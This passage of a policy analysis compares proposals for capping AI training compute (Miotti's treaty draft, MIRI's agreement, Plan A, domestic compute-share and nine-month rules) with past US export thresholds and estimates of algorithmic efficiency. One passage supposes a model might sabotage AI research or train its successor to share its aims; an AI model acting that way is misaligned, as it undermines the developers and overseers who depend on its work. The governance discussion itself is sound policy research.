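| Domestic pacing, compute shares | 70% of compute for customers, 25% for safety | Measured AI ability | Either | Numbers, but no formula |
| Domestic pacing, nine-month rule | Only models at least nine months old may do AI research | The calendar | Up | An exact rule |

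None of the drafts contains a cap indexed to algorithmic efficiency. Only Plan A's growth rate and the nine-month rule change a limit without a new decision, and neither sets a maximum number of FLOP for a model. The two drafts that do set one differ mainly in how they treat research into better algorithms, which largely determines how often that maximum would have to change.

### A yearly meeting in Geneva

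Miotti's draft sets a compute cap, the Moratorium Threshold, at 10^24 FLOP and a reporting threshold, the Danger Threshold, at 10^21 FLOP. Developers of systems above the Danger Threshold would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous abilities. States would prohibit developing, possessing or using systems above the Moratorium Threshold, for both civilian and military purposes. The draft also bans AI at or above human level, however little compute it takes.

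Article III requires the parties to meet in Geneva one year after the treaty takes effect, and at least once a year after that, to review the cap. It recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute over time because algorithms improve and people find better ways to prompt models. In a summary of the article, Miotti expects that both thresholds "will need to be lowered". But the article only requires a review, and doesn't specify how much the cap should change, a formula for changing it, or the majority needed to approve a change.

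If efficiency improved threefold a year and the first review ended in deadlock, the cap would be nine times too loose by the second.

Article VI complicates this by making an international agency responsible for adjusting both thresholds. The agency could also lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. However, the treaty only commits the parties to negotiate in good faith about creating such an agency. Until those talks succeed, the yearly conference has to adjust the thresholds alone. After that, the parties would still need to decide whether the conference or the agency has final authority.

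The draft's unit is also a problem. It defines a FLOP as a single-precision, 32-bit operation, in which the computer stores each number in 32 binary digits. Developers can train large models with shorter, less exact numbers, and Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic when they estimate what training runs cost. Miotti's definition, read literally, would count none of the operations in such a run. A drafter could fix this in one sentence, but it shows how a change in engineering practice can loosen a cap even if the parties don't change the number they review each year.

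The main objection to a draft like this is that it limits training but leaves people free to look for algorithms that need less of it. Miotti accepts the premise and answers with the yearly review. The review would probably have worked better with a default reduction, such as cutting the cap to a third of its level each year unless the parties agreed otherwise.

### Why MIRI starts below the frontier

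MIRI's agreement has the same cap, 10^24 FLOP, and a stricter second threshold. Developers would have to declare any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, get approval in advance and accept monitoring. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product. People could keep using existing models.

By 2025, some developers had already trained models with more compute than the cap allows. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Neither was the most capable model of its time. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the limit costs about a million dollars, which is very little for a large AI company.

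MIRI doesn't think today's models pose the dangers the agreement is meant to prevent. It starts the cap so low mainly because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Developers have "scaling laws", equations that predict how a model's error falls as compute rises. But the error measures how well the model predicts text, and no one can reliably convert it into an ability such as running a research project. The equations also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

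Testing would not show in time whether a model is dangerous, because developers can only measure its abilities after training it. MIRI also thinks current models may be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

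The last reason is the delay before the agreement takes effect, which MIRI imagined would be one to two years from when it published its reasoning. MIRI cites research that found the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, and adds that newer data suggest a faster fall. At the threefold rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP after that delay would match one that needed 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both fall inside that range. Much of the safety margin would therefore disappear before the agreement began, and about a year has already passed.

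After that, MIRI wants progress in algorithms to stop. The agreement would ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and monitors would check that declared training runs used only algorithms from before the agreement took effect. If this worked, efficiency would barely improve, and a fixed cap would keep allowing about the same level of capability. This may be why the draft has no index. The parties can change the thresholds once the agreement is in force, under a council whose initial members are the United States and China, but there is no formula for when or by how much.

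MIRI describes its numbers as a bet that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the algorithms of the day, and that 10^22 is not enough even with better algorithms developed illegally. The second part matters because nobody would monitor training below 10^22. The agreement would track groups of chips down to the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100s. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24, so they would reach 10^22 in about a week. MIRI concedes that groups this small probably can't be monitored reliably.

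Critics can object that such a low limit would make the world give up useful AI and the United States give up its lead. MIRI admits this but answers that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the loss. If one accepts that estimate, the argument supports a low cap, but not 10^24 over 10^23. MIRI calls its figures a best guess that negotiators should revisit.

### Plan A's timetable

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which the race to build superintelligence ends badly. Plan A, its scenario for avoiding that outcome, describes a deal year by year. It recommends the deal and predicts its effects.

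The scenario restricts different things at different times:

| Period | What the deal restricts | What changes the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to stop racing | |
| From about 2030 | The use of new training algorithms, which developers must publish | The member countries, called the Consortium, decide which are too dangerous to use |
| Early 2030s | Growth in the production of chips and robots, to fourfold a year | A fixed growth rate |
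| About 2035 | Nearly all further gains in AI ability | AI matches top human experts at almost every task |
| 2040 | Superintelligence becomes permissible | A judgement that people can trust the AI systems |

The production limit comes closest to a cap that moves by formula, but it covers a country's hardware, not the compute used for one model. The American limit in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different chips into a number of H100s. The formula doesn't depend on what AI can do, so if models turned out to be more dangerous than expected in 2033, the limit would still rise on schedule unless the Consortium stepped in.

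By contrast, the pause in about 2035 depends on AI ability rather than the date, so faster progress would bring it forward. But the threshold, "top human experts at almost every task", doesn't specify a test, so two governments could easily disagree about whether a model had reached it.

Plan A lets hardware grow partly to gain the economic benefits of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind it, told Semafor's *View* that they are "not exactly de-growthers". The plan would slow software progress by requiring companies to publish all their AI research. A company that can't keep a better algorithm to itself has less reason to spend money finding one, and its rivals can catch up.

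### What happens if Plan A breaks down

The most serious criticism of the plan also concerns growing hardware. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal holds back software from about 2030 while total compute rises about 100-fold by 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapses, developers can use all of that compute at once.

Forethought quantifies this using the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold increases, so if the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would then take two weeks. By 2040 there would have been four tenfold increases, making the explosion about 600 times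 faster, so it would take less than a day. Whoever broke the deal could also start using algorithms that companies had published and the Consortium had forbidden.

The AI Futures Project accepts that unused compute could lead to a very fast intelligence explosion. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's newest computers if the deal fails. This would remove some of the danger if both governments acted on it at such a bad moment, but the published algorithms would remain because they can be stored on an ordinary laptop.

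The factor of 600 is also uncertain, since it extends one rough estimate across four tenfold steps. And people would have had ten more years to learn how to make AI safe, which might matter more than the speed. Still, Forethought seems right that leaving Plan A becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. MIRI's agreement has a milder version of the same problem, because idle chips and better chip designs could also accumulate while its cap is in force.

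Other readers objected that Plan A is too lax about algorithms. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers who can publish freely will probably find an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that limits on large data centres would then achieve little. The commenter wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. Replies pointed out that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that if only the US and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret. One of the scenario's authors nonetheless conceded that a near-total halt, which the scenario includes as "Plan S", might be better than Plan A.

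Another commenter suggested reversing the plan by restricting the supply of compute heavily and letting algorithms improve. The commenter guessed that this would often gain 15 to 30 years. But if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would grow about 14-million-fold in 15 years. The suggestion works only if a shortage of compute also greatly slows the discovery of better algorithms. That may well be true, but nobody has been able to test it.

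Friedman raises a political objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that inspectors can show whether a state is complying but can't give it a reason to keep complying as technology, leaders and relative power change. Friedman adds that the plan aims to cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute with monitoring systems that mostly don't exist yet. The team behind the scenario does not claim to have solved this. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) wrote that they still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

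### Compute shares that depend on measured ability

The domestic proposals of August 2026 were prepared in less than a week in response to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. They would limit how companies divide up their compute, but not the total. At least 70 per cent would go to running existing models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable.

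For a company with 100,000 chips, this means 70,000 for customers, 25,000 for safety and 5,000 for everything else, including training. Some of the safety work is expected to improve models anyway, which the projections count as worth another 5 per cent of the chips, so the company would be developing new abilities with the equivalent of 10,000 chips.

The safety share would start at about 5 per cent, because regulators can't easily tell safety research from ordinary AI research. Companies would therefore have to publish the results and most of the code, so a company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. If the arrangement produced safety work without advancing AI capabilities too much, the government would raise the share to 25 per cent.

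The government would also measure the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares according to the results, which makes measured ability the trigger variable. One suggested yardstick is an index like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to put models on one scale. Ideally, the measurement would also include some private tests and concentrate on risky abilities such as automating AI research.

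But the proposal has no formula, such as one that raises the customer share from 70 to 80 per cent if the index grows by more than a certain number of points in a year. The numbers are not settled either. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, give an example with 80 per cent for customers and 20 per cent for research and development, which leaves far more room for research than 5 per cent does.

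A cap set as a share also loosens automatically as a company buys chips. If the company with 100,000 chips doubled its stock every year, its 5 per cent would exceed 100,000 chips in the fifth year. The government could tighten the shares in response, to as low as zero. To hold down the amount of research and not just its proportion, a drafter would have to add an absolute limit.

The paper acknowledges that fixed shares gain most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. It favors slowing down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety. It therefore favors eventually basing limits on an assessment of each company's risk, if regulators could do this competently.

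The starting date also depends on AI's abilities. The authors are confident that strict limits should begin around the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. The trigger is awkward because no company will actually face that choice. The authors admit that by the time everyone agrees this point has been reached, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones.

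### The nine-month rule

As an alternative to compute shares, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A model finished on 1 January could help with research from 1 October. The limit rises each time a model reaches that age, without a meeting, an index or a vote.

The rule slows research more when AI is improving faster. Suppose that each new generation of models doubles the speed of research. If a generation takes nine months, companies have to work with models one generation old, which halves their research speed. If it takes three months, their models are three generations old, which cuts their speed to an eighth. People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow research only a little.

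The delay would also give outsiders time to examine a model before it helped build its successor. This matters if a model might sabotage the research or train its successor to share its aims. Companies usually use models in their own research before releasing them to the public. With the delay, they would probably release them first, which would give society more warning.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as AI research and when a model was finished. Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and judge whether it was helping with research, perhaps with exceptions for safety work and testing. Companies also keep training models after the main run. If a small update restarted the nine months, they would avoid useful fixes. If it didn't, they could improve an old model until it was practically a new one. A limit on post-training like MIRI's would be one way to separate small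 updates from new models.

The rule also controls only the pace of progress, so any model will eventually qualify, however dangerous it is. The paper also discusses a fixed ceiling on the ability of models used in research, and suggests that a single country could adopt one only if the ceiling was fairly high.

The usual objection to these domestic limits is that China would overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. Scher and colleagues had estimated that a one-sided American pause would gain only about six months. Either way, the AI Futures Project argues that the United States could use the time and speed up again if China were about to take the lead.

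This is in effect an escalator clause. Its trigger, "imminent" Chinese dominance, is as loose as the one in Article 21 of the 1930 naval treaty. A trigger this loose may be acceptable in domestic law, where no other party has relied on the limit, but in a treaty it would invite the kind of dispute that the naval powers had in 1936.

### A threshold that other people would fill in

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made a more cautious proposal, also in response to the employees' statement. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that the government first specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies pass that point, the government would give them incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

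This identifies a variable that could trigger a limit, but not the value at which it would do so. The authors do not recommend applying any limit yet, and aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harm from badly designed regulation. They would rather prepare the measurements and the means of verification first. The Institute for Progress's full report recommends that Washington use its new dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI abilities. This is a small request compared with the treaty drafts, but it is the only one of these ideas that matches talks the two governments have already agreed to hold.

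## How compute thresholds in existing law have been moved

Governments have already written compute thresholds into domestic law, and some have had to change them. These thresholds trigger licensing or reporting requirements rather than cap compute, so they show how officials revise a figure but not how states would bargain over one. US officials changed the threshold in their export controls on computers eight times between 1994 and 2006. No government is known to have changed a threshold for AI training.

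### A limit that rose almost a thousandfold

In the 1990s an American company needed a licence to sell a fast computer to certain countries, because such machines help design nuclear weapons, break codes and manage battles. The Commerce Department measured their speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit reached 190,000 MTOPS in 2002. One H100 chip, at the speed implied by MIRI's figures, is about 5,000 times faster than that.

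From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, needed no licence, while tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table gives the limits for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries, using figures from a Congressional Research Service report, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The first two figures predate the tiers.

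| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Time since the last change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | About 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | About 2 years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 3½ years |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 7 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 4 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 months |

From 1996 until August 2000, military buyers in tier 3 had a lower limit than civilian ones. After the 1996 increase in the limits, the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

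The United States tended to move before its partners. In 1993 it decided to raise the limit in its supercomputer agreement with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan protested and would accept only 1,500. In 2002 it raised its limit to 190,000 while the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum of 33 countries that coordinates export controls, stayed at 28,000. State Department officials warned that this could make future agreement harder. The forum seems to have adopted the same limit anyway that December, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) describes the move from 28,000 to 190,000 in the American regulations as carrying out the forum's December 2002 revisions.

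### The waiting period Congress imposed

Until 1997 the executive branch could raise the limit without asking Congress. After it did so in 1996, Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to get 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and an American computer turned up at a weapons research institute run by the Chinese military.

In November 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The heads of five agencies then had ten days to object, and a single objection meant that the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting six months. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days. The amended law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, says the report must cover at least how far other countries could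 already supply such computers, "all potential uses of military significance", and what those uses would mean for American security.

The wait applied only to the notification level, so the two numbers could move at different times. In August 2000 President Clinton raised the licensing limit to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, while the notification level stayed at 12,500 until February 2001. During those months, a company selling a 20,000-MTOPS machine to China needed no licence unless one of the agencies objected.

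The six-month wait did little to make increases less frequent. The White House announced the next increase on 1 February 2000, as one wait ended. The new notification level took effect on 14 August, and another announcement followed on 30 August. Clinton announced another increase in January 2001, before the wait from August had ended. A waiting period in a treaty could have as little effect, because a party that wants a looser limit can always have its next request ready.

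### What the auditors found

GAO repeatedly found the president's reports inadequate. *Export Controls* (1999) stated in its subtitle that they did not fully address the legal requirements, and *Export Controls* (2001) reached much the same conclusion about the increase to 85,000 MTOPS.

The next increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, is the best documented. In August 2001 an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a higher limit. The president's report justified the new limit by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which came close to that speed, would be widely available in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) says that auditors contacted all ten companies named in the president's report and found that only Unisys was making such a server in May 2002. Some of the others had no plans to make one.

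Commerce could have studied foreign availability itself. Its officials told GAO they hadn't because industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources. Industry had warned that foreign competitors would capture the market if the limit stayed where it was. But Commerce received only 16 licence applications in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold none of these systems to China, Russia or India that year.

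The report to Congress was weakest on security. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. An Energy Department study had concluded in 2001 that a computer with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS, about a nineteenth of the new limit, would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. Defense officials told the auditors that the administration had based the limit on the market and on what it believed it could control, not on military uses.

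The executive branch replied that limits on single machines no longer worked because buyers could link many small computers into a cluster. GAO's own *Export Controls* (2000) had reported clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, built from ordinary parts, when the licensing limit was 28,000. But a 2001 Defense Department analysis found that a cluster was less capable than a single fast machine, and clusters were hard to run, so the limit still had some effect. The old limit probably could not last, as the executive branch argued, but GAO was right that nobody had properly checked how much harm the new one would do.

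The unit was harder to change than the number. A 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments called MTOPS a poor measure, and by 2000 government and industry experts told GAO that it was outdated. But Congress had written MTOPS into the law, and the commerce secretary said in 2002 that replacing it needed a new statute. In February 2006 the president switched to a limit of 0.75 "weighted teraflops", a unit that counts trillions of operations per second and gives extra weight to some designs. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the agencies had not documented how they chose the new limit. Of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since the 2002 increase, 28 would have needed no licence under the new limit.

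The limit went up five times between July 1999 and January 2002 while it was still measured in a unit that experts had rejected years before. A compute treaty that defined FLOP badly could easily have the same problem, with regular meetings to adjust the number but no procedure for correcting the definition.

### Why export limits rise and a training cap would fall

An export limit is useful only while buyers can't get the same thing elsewhere. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit of 7,000 would have covered many ordinary office machines. Enforcing it would have cost American companies sales and kept very little from China. As faster hardware becomes widely available, an export limit has to rise to stay above it, even if the machines it no longer covers are as useful for designing weapons as before.

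A cap on training compute is instead meant to keep anyone from building certain models, so it has to fall as algorithms improve. The spread of hardware is no reason to raise the cap, and it makes the cap harder to enforce because more people own enough chips to break it.

The pressure from industry would probably be the same in both cases, though. The companies that wanted a higher MTOPS limit were few and well organised, and could point to a particular product they wanted to sell. Nobody had a comparable commercial interest in a lower limit, and none of the seven changes in the table was a reduction. The main resistance came from Congress, where the House voted 217 to 207 in May 2003 against repealing the 1997 rules. If officials had to decide on each reduction in a cap, they would have to resist a similar lobby every time, whereas with automatic reductions the lobby would have to argue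 for an exception.

### A threshold tied to published models

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It included an AI threshold that could change automatically. The rule mainly concerned chips, but it also created the first export control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and without which it can't run. A model is "open-weight" if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and "closed" if the developer keeps them private.

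According to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule required a licence to export closed weights if the developer had trained the model with more than 10^26 operations. Open weights were exempt because anyone could already download them. Closed models were also exempt if they were less powerful than the best open model, and this second exemption made the threshold adjustable.

Two law firms described the control's test differently, one in terms of compute and the other in terms of ability. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* says that the control did not cover any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model had needed, so the threshold could "float upwards". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says that it did not cover closed models "less powerful" than the most advanced open ones, even those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

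The difference between the two tests would matter as algorithms improved. Suppose the best open model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, and a company wants to export a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26. Under the compute test, the closed model is exempt. Then someone publishes a better open model that took only 2 × 10^26. Read literally, the compute test now brings the closed model under control, even though open models have improved. Under the ability test, a better open model could only widen the exemption, but someone would have to decide which of two models was more powerful. Exporters could classify their own models, using government guidance or technical opinions, or ask the bureau to do it.

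Under either test, a Chinese company could have loosened the American threshold by publishing a large enough model, much as Japan raised the battleship gun limit in 1937 by staying out of the treaty. This makes sense for an export control, because withholding a model that is worse than a free one achieves little. In a safety treaty, the same formula would reward the first developer to publish a dangerous model by making similar models legal for everyone else.

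The threshold never had time to change. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump took office, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. That spring, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told his staff not to enforce it. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a notice by the law firm Akin Gump, calls this a rescission, although an instruction not to enforce a rule does not formally repeal it. Even if the rule had been enforced, the original threshold would have applied at first, because no model was known to have used more than 10^26 operations in early 2025.

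### AI thresholds that officials may revise

Most other laws and bills with a training threshold leave changes to an official or a legislature:

| Law or bill | Threshold in operations | Who may change it | Changes by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Secretary of Commerce | None before Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | European Commission | None known |
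| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | A new state agency | The governor vetoed the bill |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Legislature, with yearly advice | None known |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Legislature | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The executive order required the commerce secretary to update the technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis". It also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order lasted less than fifteen months, so it provides little evidence of how well such a power works.

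The European threshold has lasted longer. Article 51 of the AI Act concerns general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer can still argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users.

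The Commission can also raise or lower the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of regulation it adopts itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to block it and can extend this by another three. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but contains no formula or timetable.

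The Commission seems not to have used this power by December 2026, two and a half years after the EU adopted the act in June 2024. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a nine-month doubling rate for algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP to train in June 2024 would need about 10^24 in December 2026. The original GPT-4 is above the threshold, but DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B fall below it, even though both are stronger than GPT-4 by most measures.

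There are understandable reasons to leave the threshold unchanged. Rising budgets are a reason to raise it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The Commission can also deal with a worrying small model individually. The duties are still new, and older models are in a transition period. But each of these reasons could apply just as well next year, and Article 51 sets no deadline for a decision.

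California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions behind the law's threshold by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to recommend changes to the legislature. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. It can't change the threshold, whereas SB 1047, the earlier bill, would have let a new state agency do so directly. New York's RAISE Act sets up an oversight office whose annual reports would be a natural place to propose a new figure, but the 10^26 threshold is in the statute, and changing it seems to require another act.

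A yearly review is more likely to happen if the law sets the interval. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey of American federal agencies, which were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear deadline, such as "at least every X years". The article also suggests letting an agency issue a new threshold first and take public comments afterwards, because an outdated definition can be useless or even harmful. This would shorten the delay once an agency had decided to act. It would not have helped with MTOPS, where the changes came quickly but without the analysis.

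## Measuring algorithmic efficiency for a treaty index

To index a cap to algorithmic efficiency, the parties need a figure for how fast it improves. Published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. After three years, a cap that followed the lowest estimate would be about a quarter of its original size, while one that followed the highest would be less than 1/200,000 of it. Few governments would sign a formula that didn't specify which rate to use. However, researchers have used the term "algorithmic efficiency" for several different measures, and a treaty needs only one of them.

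### Effective compute at the cap

A training run of *C* FLOP has an effective compute of *G* × *C*, where *G* is the efficiency gain since the base year. To measure *G*, the parties could pick a score on agreed tests. If reaching that score took *A* FLOP with the best methods of the base year and takes *B* now, then *G* = *A* / *B*.

For example, suppose reaching the score took 8 × 10^23 FLOP in the base year and takes 5 × 10^22 FLOP two years later. Efficiency has risen 16-fold, or fourfold a year. A run at a cap of 10^24 FLOP then has effective compute of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the parties would have to cut the cap to 6.25 × 10^22 FLOP to restore the original limit.

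Researchers often report a halving time instead. If the compute needed halves every *h* months, the yearly gain is 2^(12/*h*), so a halving time of eight months gives a 2.8-fold yearly gain and a halving time of two months gives a 64-fold gain.

A single number can describe the gain only if new methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, drop this assumption and write the gain as a function of compute, *f*(*C*), so that a new method using *C* / *f*(*C*) FLOP matches an old one using *C*. This suits a treaty well because one only needs to know the gain at the original cap. If *C* is that cap and the old method is the best one available at signing, the corrected cap is *C* / *f*(*C*).

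### Fitting a formula to many models

The familiar figure of threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, on standard passages. They started from a known formula:

loss = *a* / *N*^*α* + *b* / *D*^*β*

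Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the amount of training data. The other letters are fitted constants. To capture progress, Ho and colleagues treated *N* and *D* as if they grew by a fixed percentage for each year later a model was released. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute.

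The formula was chosen from about 90 versions because it did well at predicting models left out of the fit. It gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain per year (1.8 to 6.3). The result covers only pre-training, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relied on a 2024 study when it put the rate at two- to sixfold.

The method assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms and data at any given date, but the companies that train the largest models may also have the best methods, and the fit can't easily separate the effects of scale from those of better methods. Anson Ho discusses this problem in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Parker Whitfill had argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal"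 of his own paper. Updated data also widened the confidence interval to between 1.5- and 64-fold a year.

Loss on old texts is also a poor guide to the abilities that matter for a treaty. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI abilities, are a better guide, but models soon get nearly everything right on them, so no single benchmark covers a long period. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) got around this problem by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, and that the model scores 50% when the two are equal. Many models had taken several of the same tests, so they could use the results to link easy benchmarks to hard ones.

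They then related capability to training compute *F*:

capability = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

The slope *k* is how much extra compute increases capability when the methods stay the same, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*). With the average values, Δ*b* = 0.297 and *k* = 0.168, that factor is about six.

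The weak point is *k*, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The first two generations implied yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, but the third implied twentyfold. The third generation had a lower *k*, so compute accounted for less of the improvement in AI and better methods for more. The researchers distrusted this result but saw no good reason to exclude it. Across the three generations, the range for the yearly gain is 1- to 50-fold.

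In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, measured progress without a formula of this kind. Scher divided a commercial index that averages ten benchmarks into levels five points apart. For each level, Scher tracked the least compute any model had yet used to reach it, and measured how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025.

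The median across the levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the same levels, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. Individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, and a commenter took such figures as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two unusually expensive models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

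### Experiments on the methods themselves

All these estimates depend on which models companies happened to build. A more direct approach is to retrain models with old and new methods until they reach the same target. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They rebuilt 15 published models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

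Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the measured contribution of better algorithms depends heavily on the performance target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. But old methods might need an impractical amount of compute to reach a hard target, in which case algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the progress.

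Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar experiment on language models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe (a model design with its training settings) and a public training dataset. They trained combinations of these from scratch with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, the newest recipe reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold, and the newest data reduced it 12-fold. Together, they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is roughly a third of the product of the separate gains.

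Their interval, 1.49 to 1.65, is by far the narrowest in this literature, but it covers little beyond random variation in their own experiment. They warn that other benchmarks or larger models could give very different numbers.

Gundlach and colleagues started from a small modern model and replaced one component at a time with an older version, a method called ablation. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested reduced it 7.9-fold together, while multiplying the individual savings predicted a 21.7-fold reduction. A treaty body therefore couldn't calculate an index by listing known innovations and multiplying their effects.

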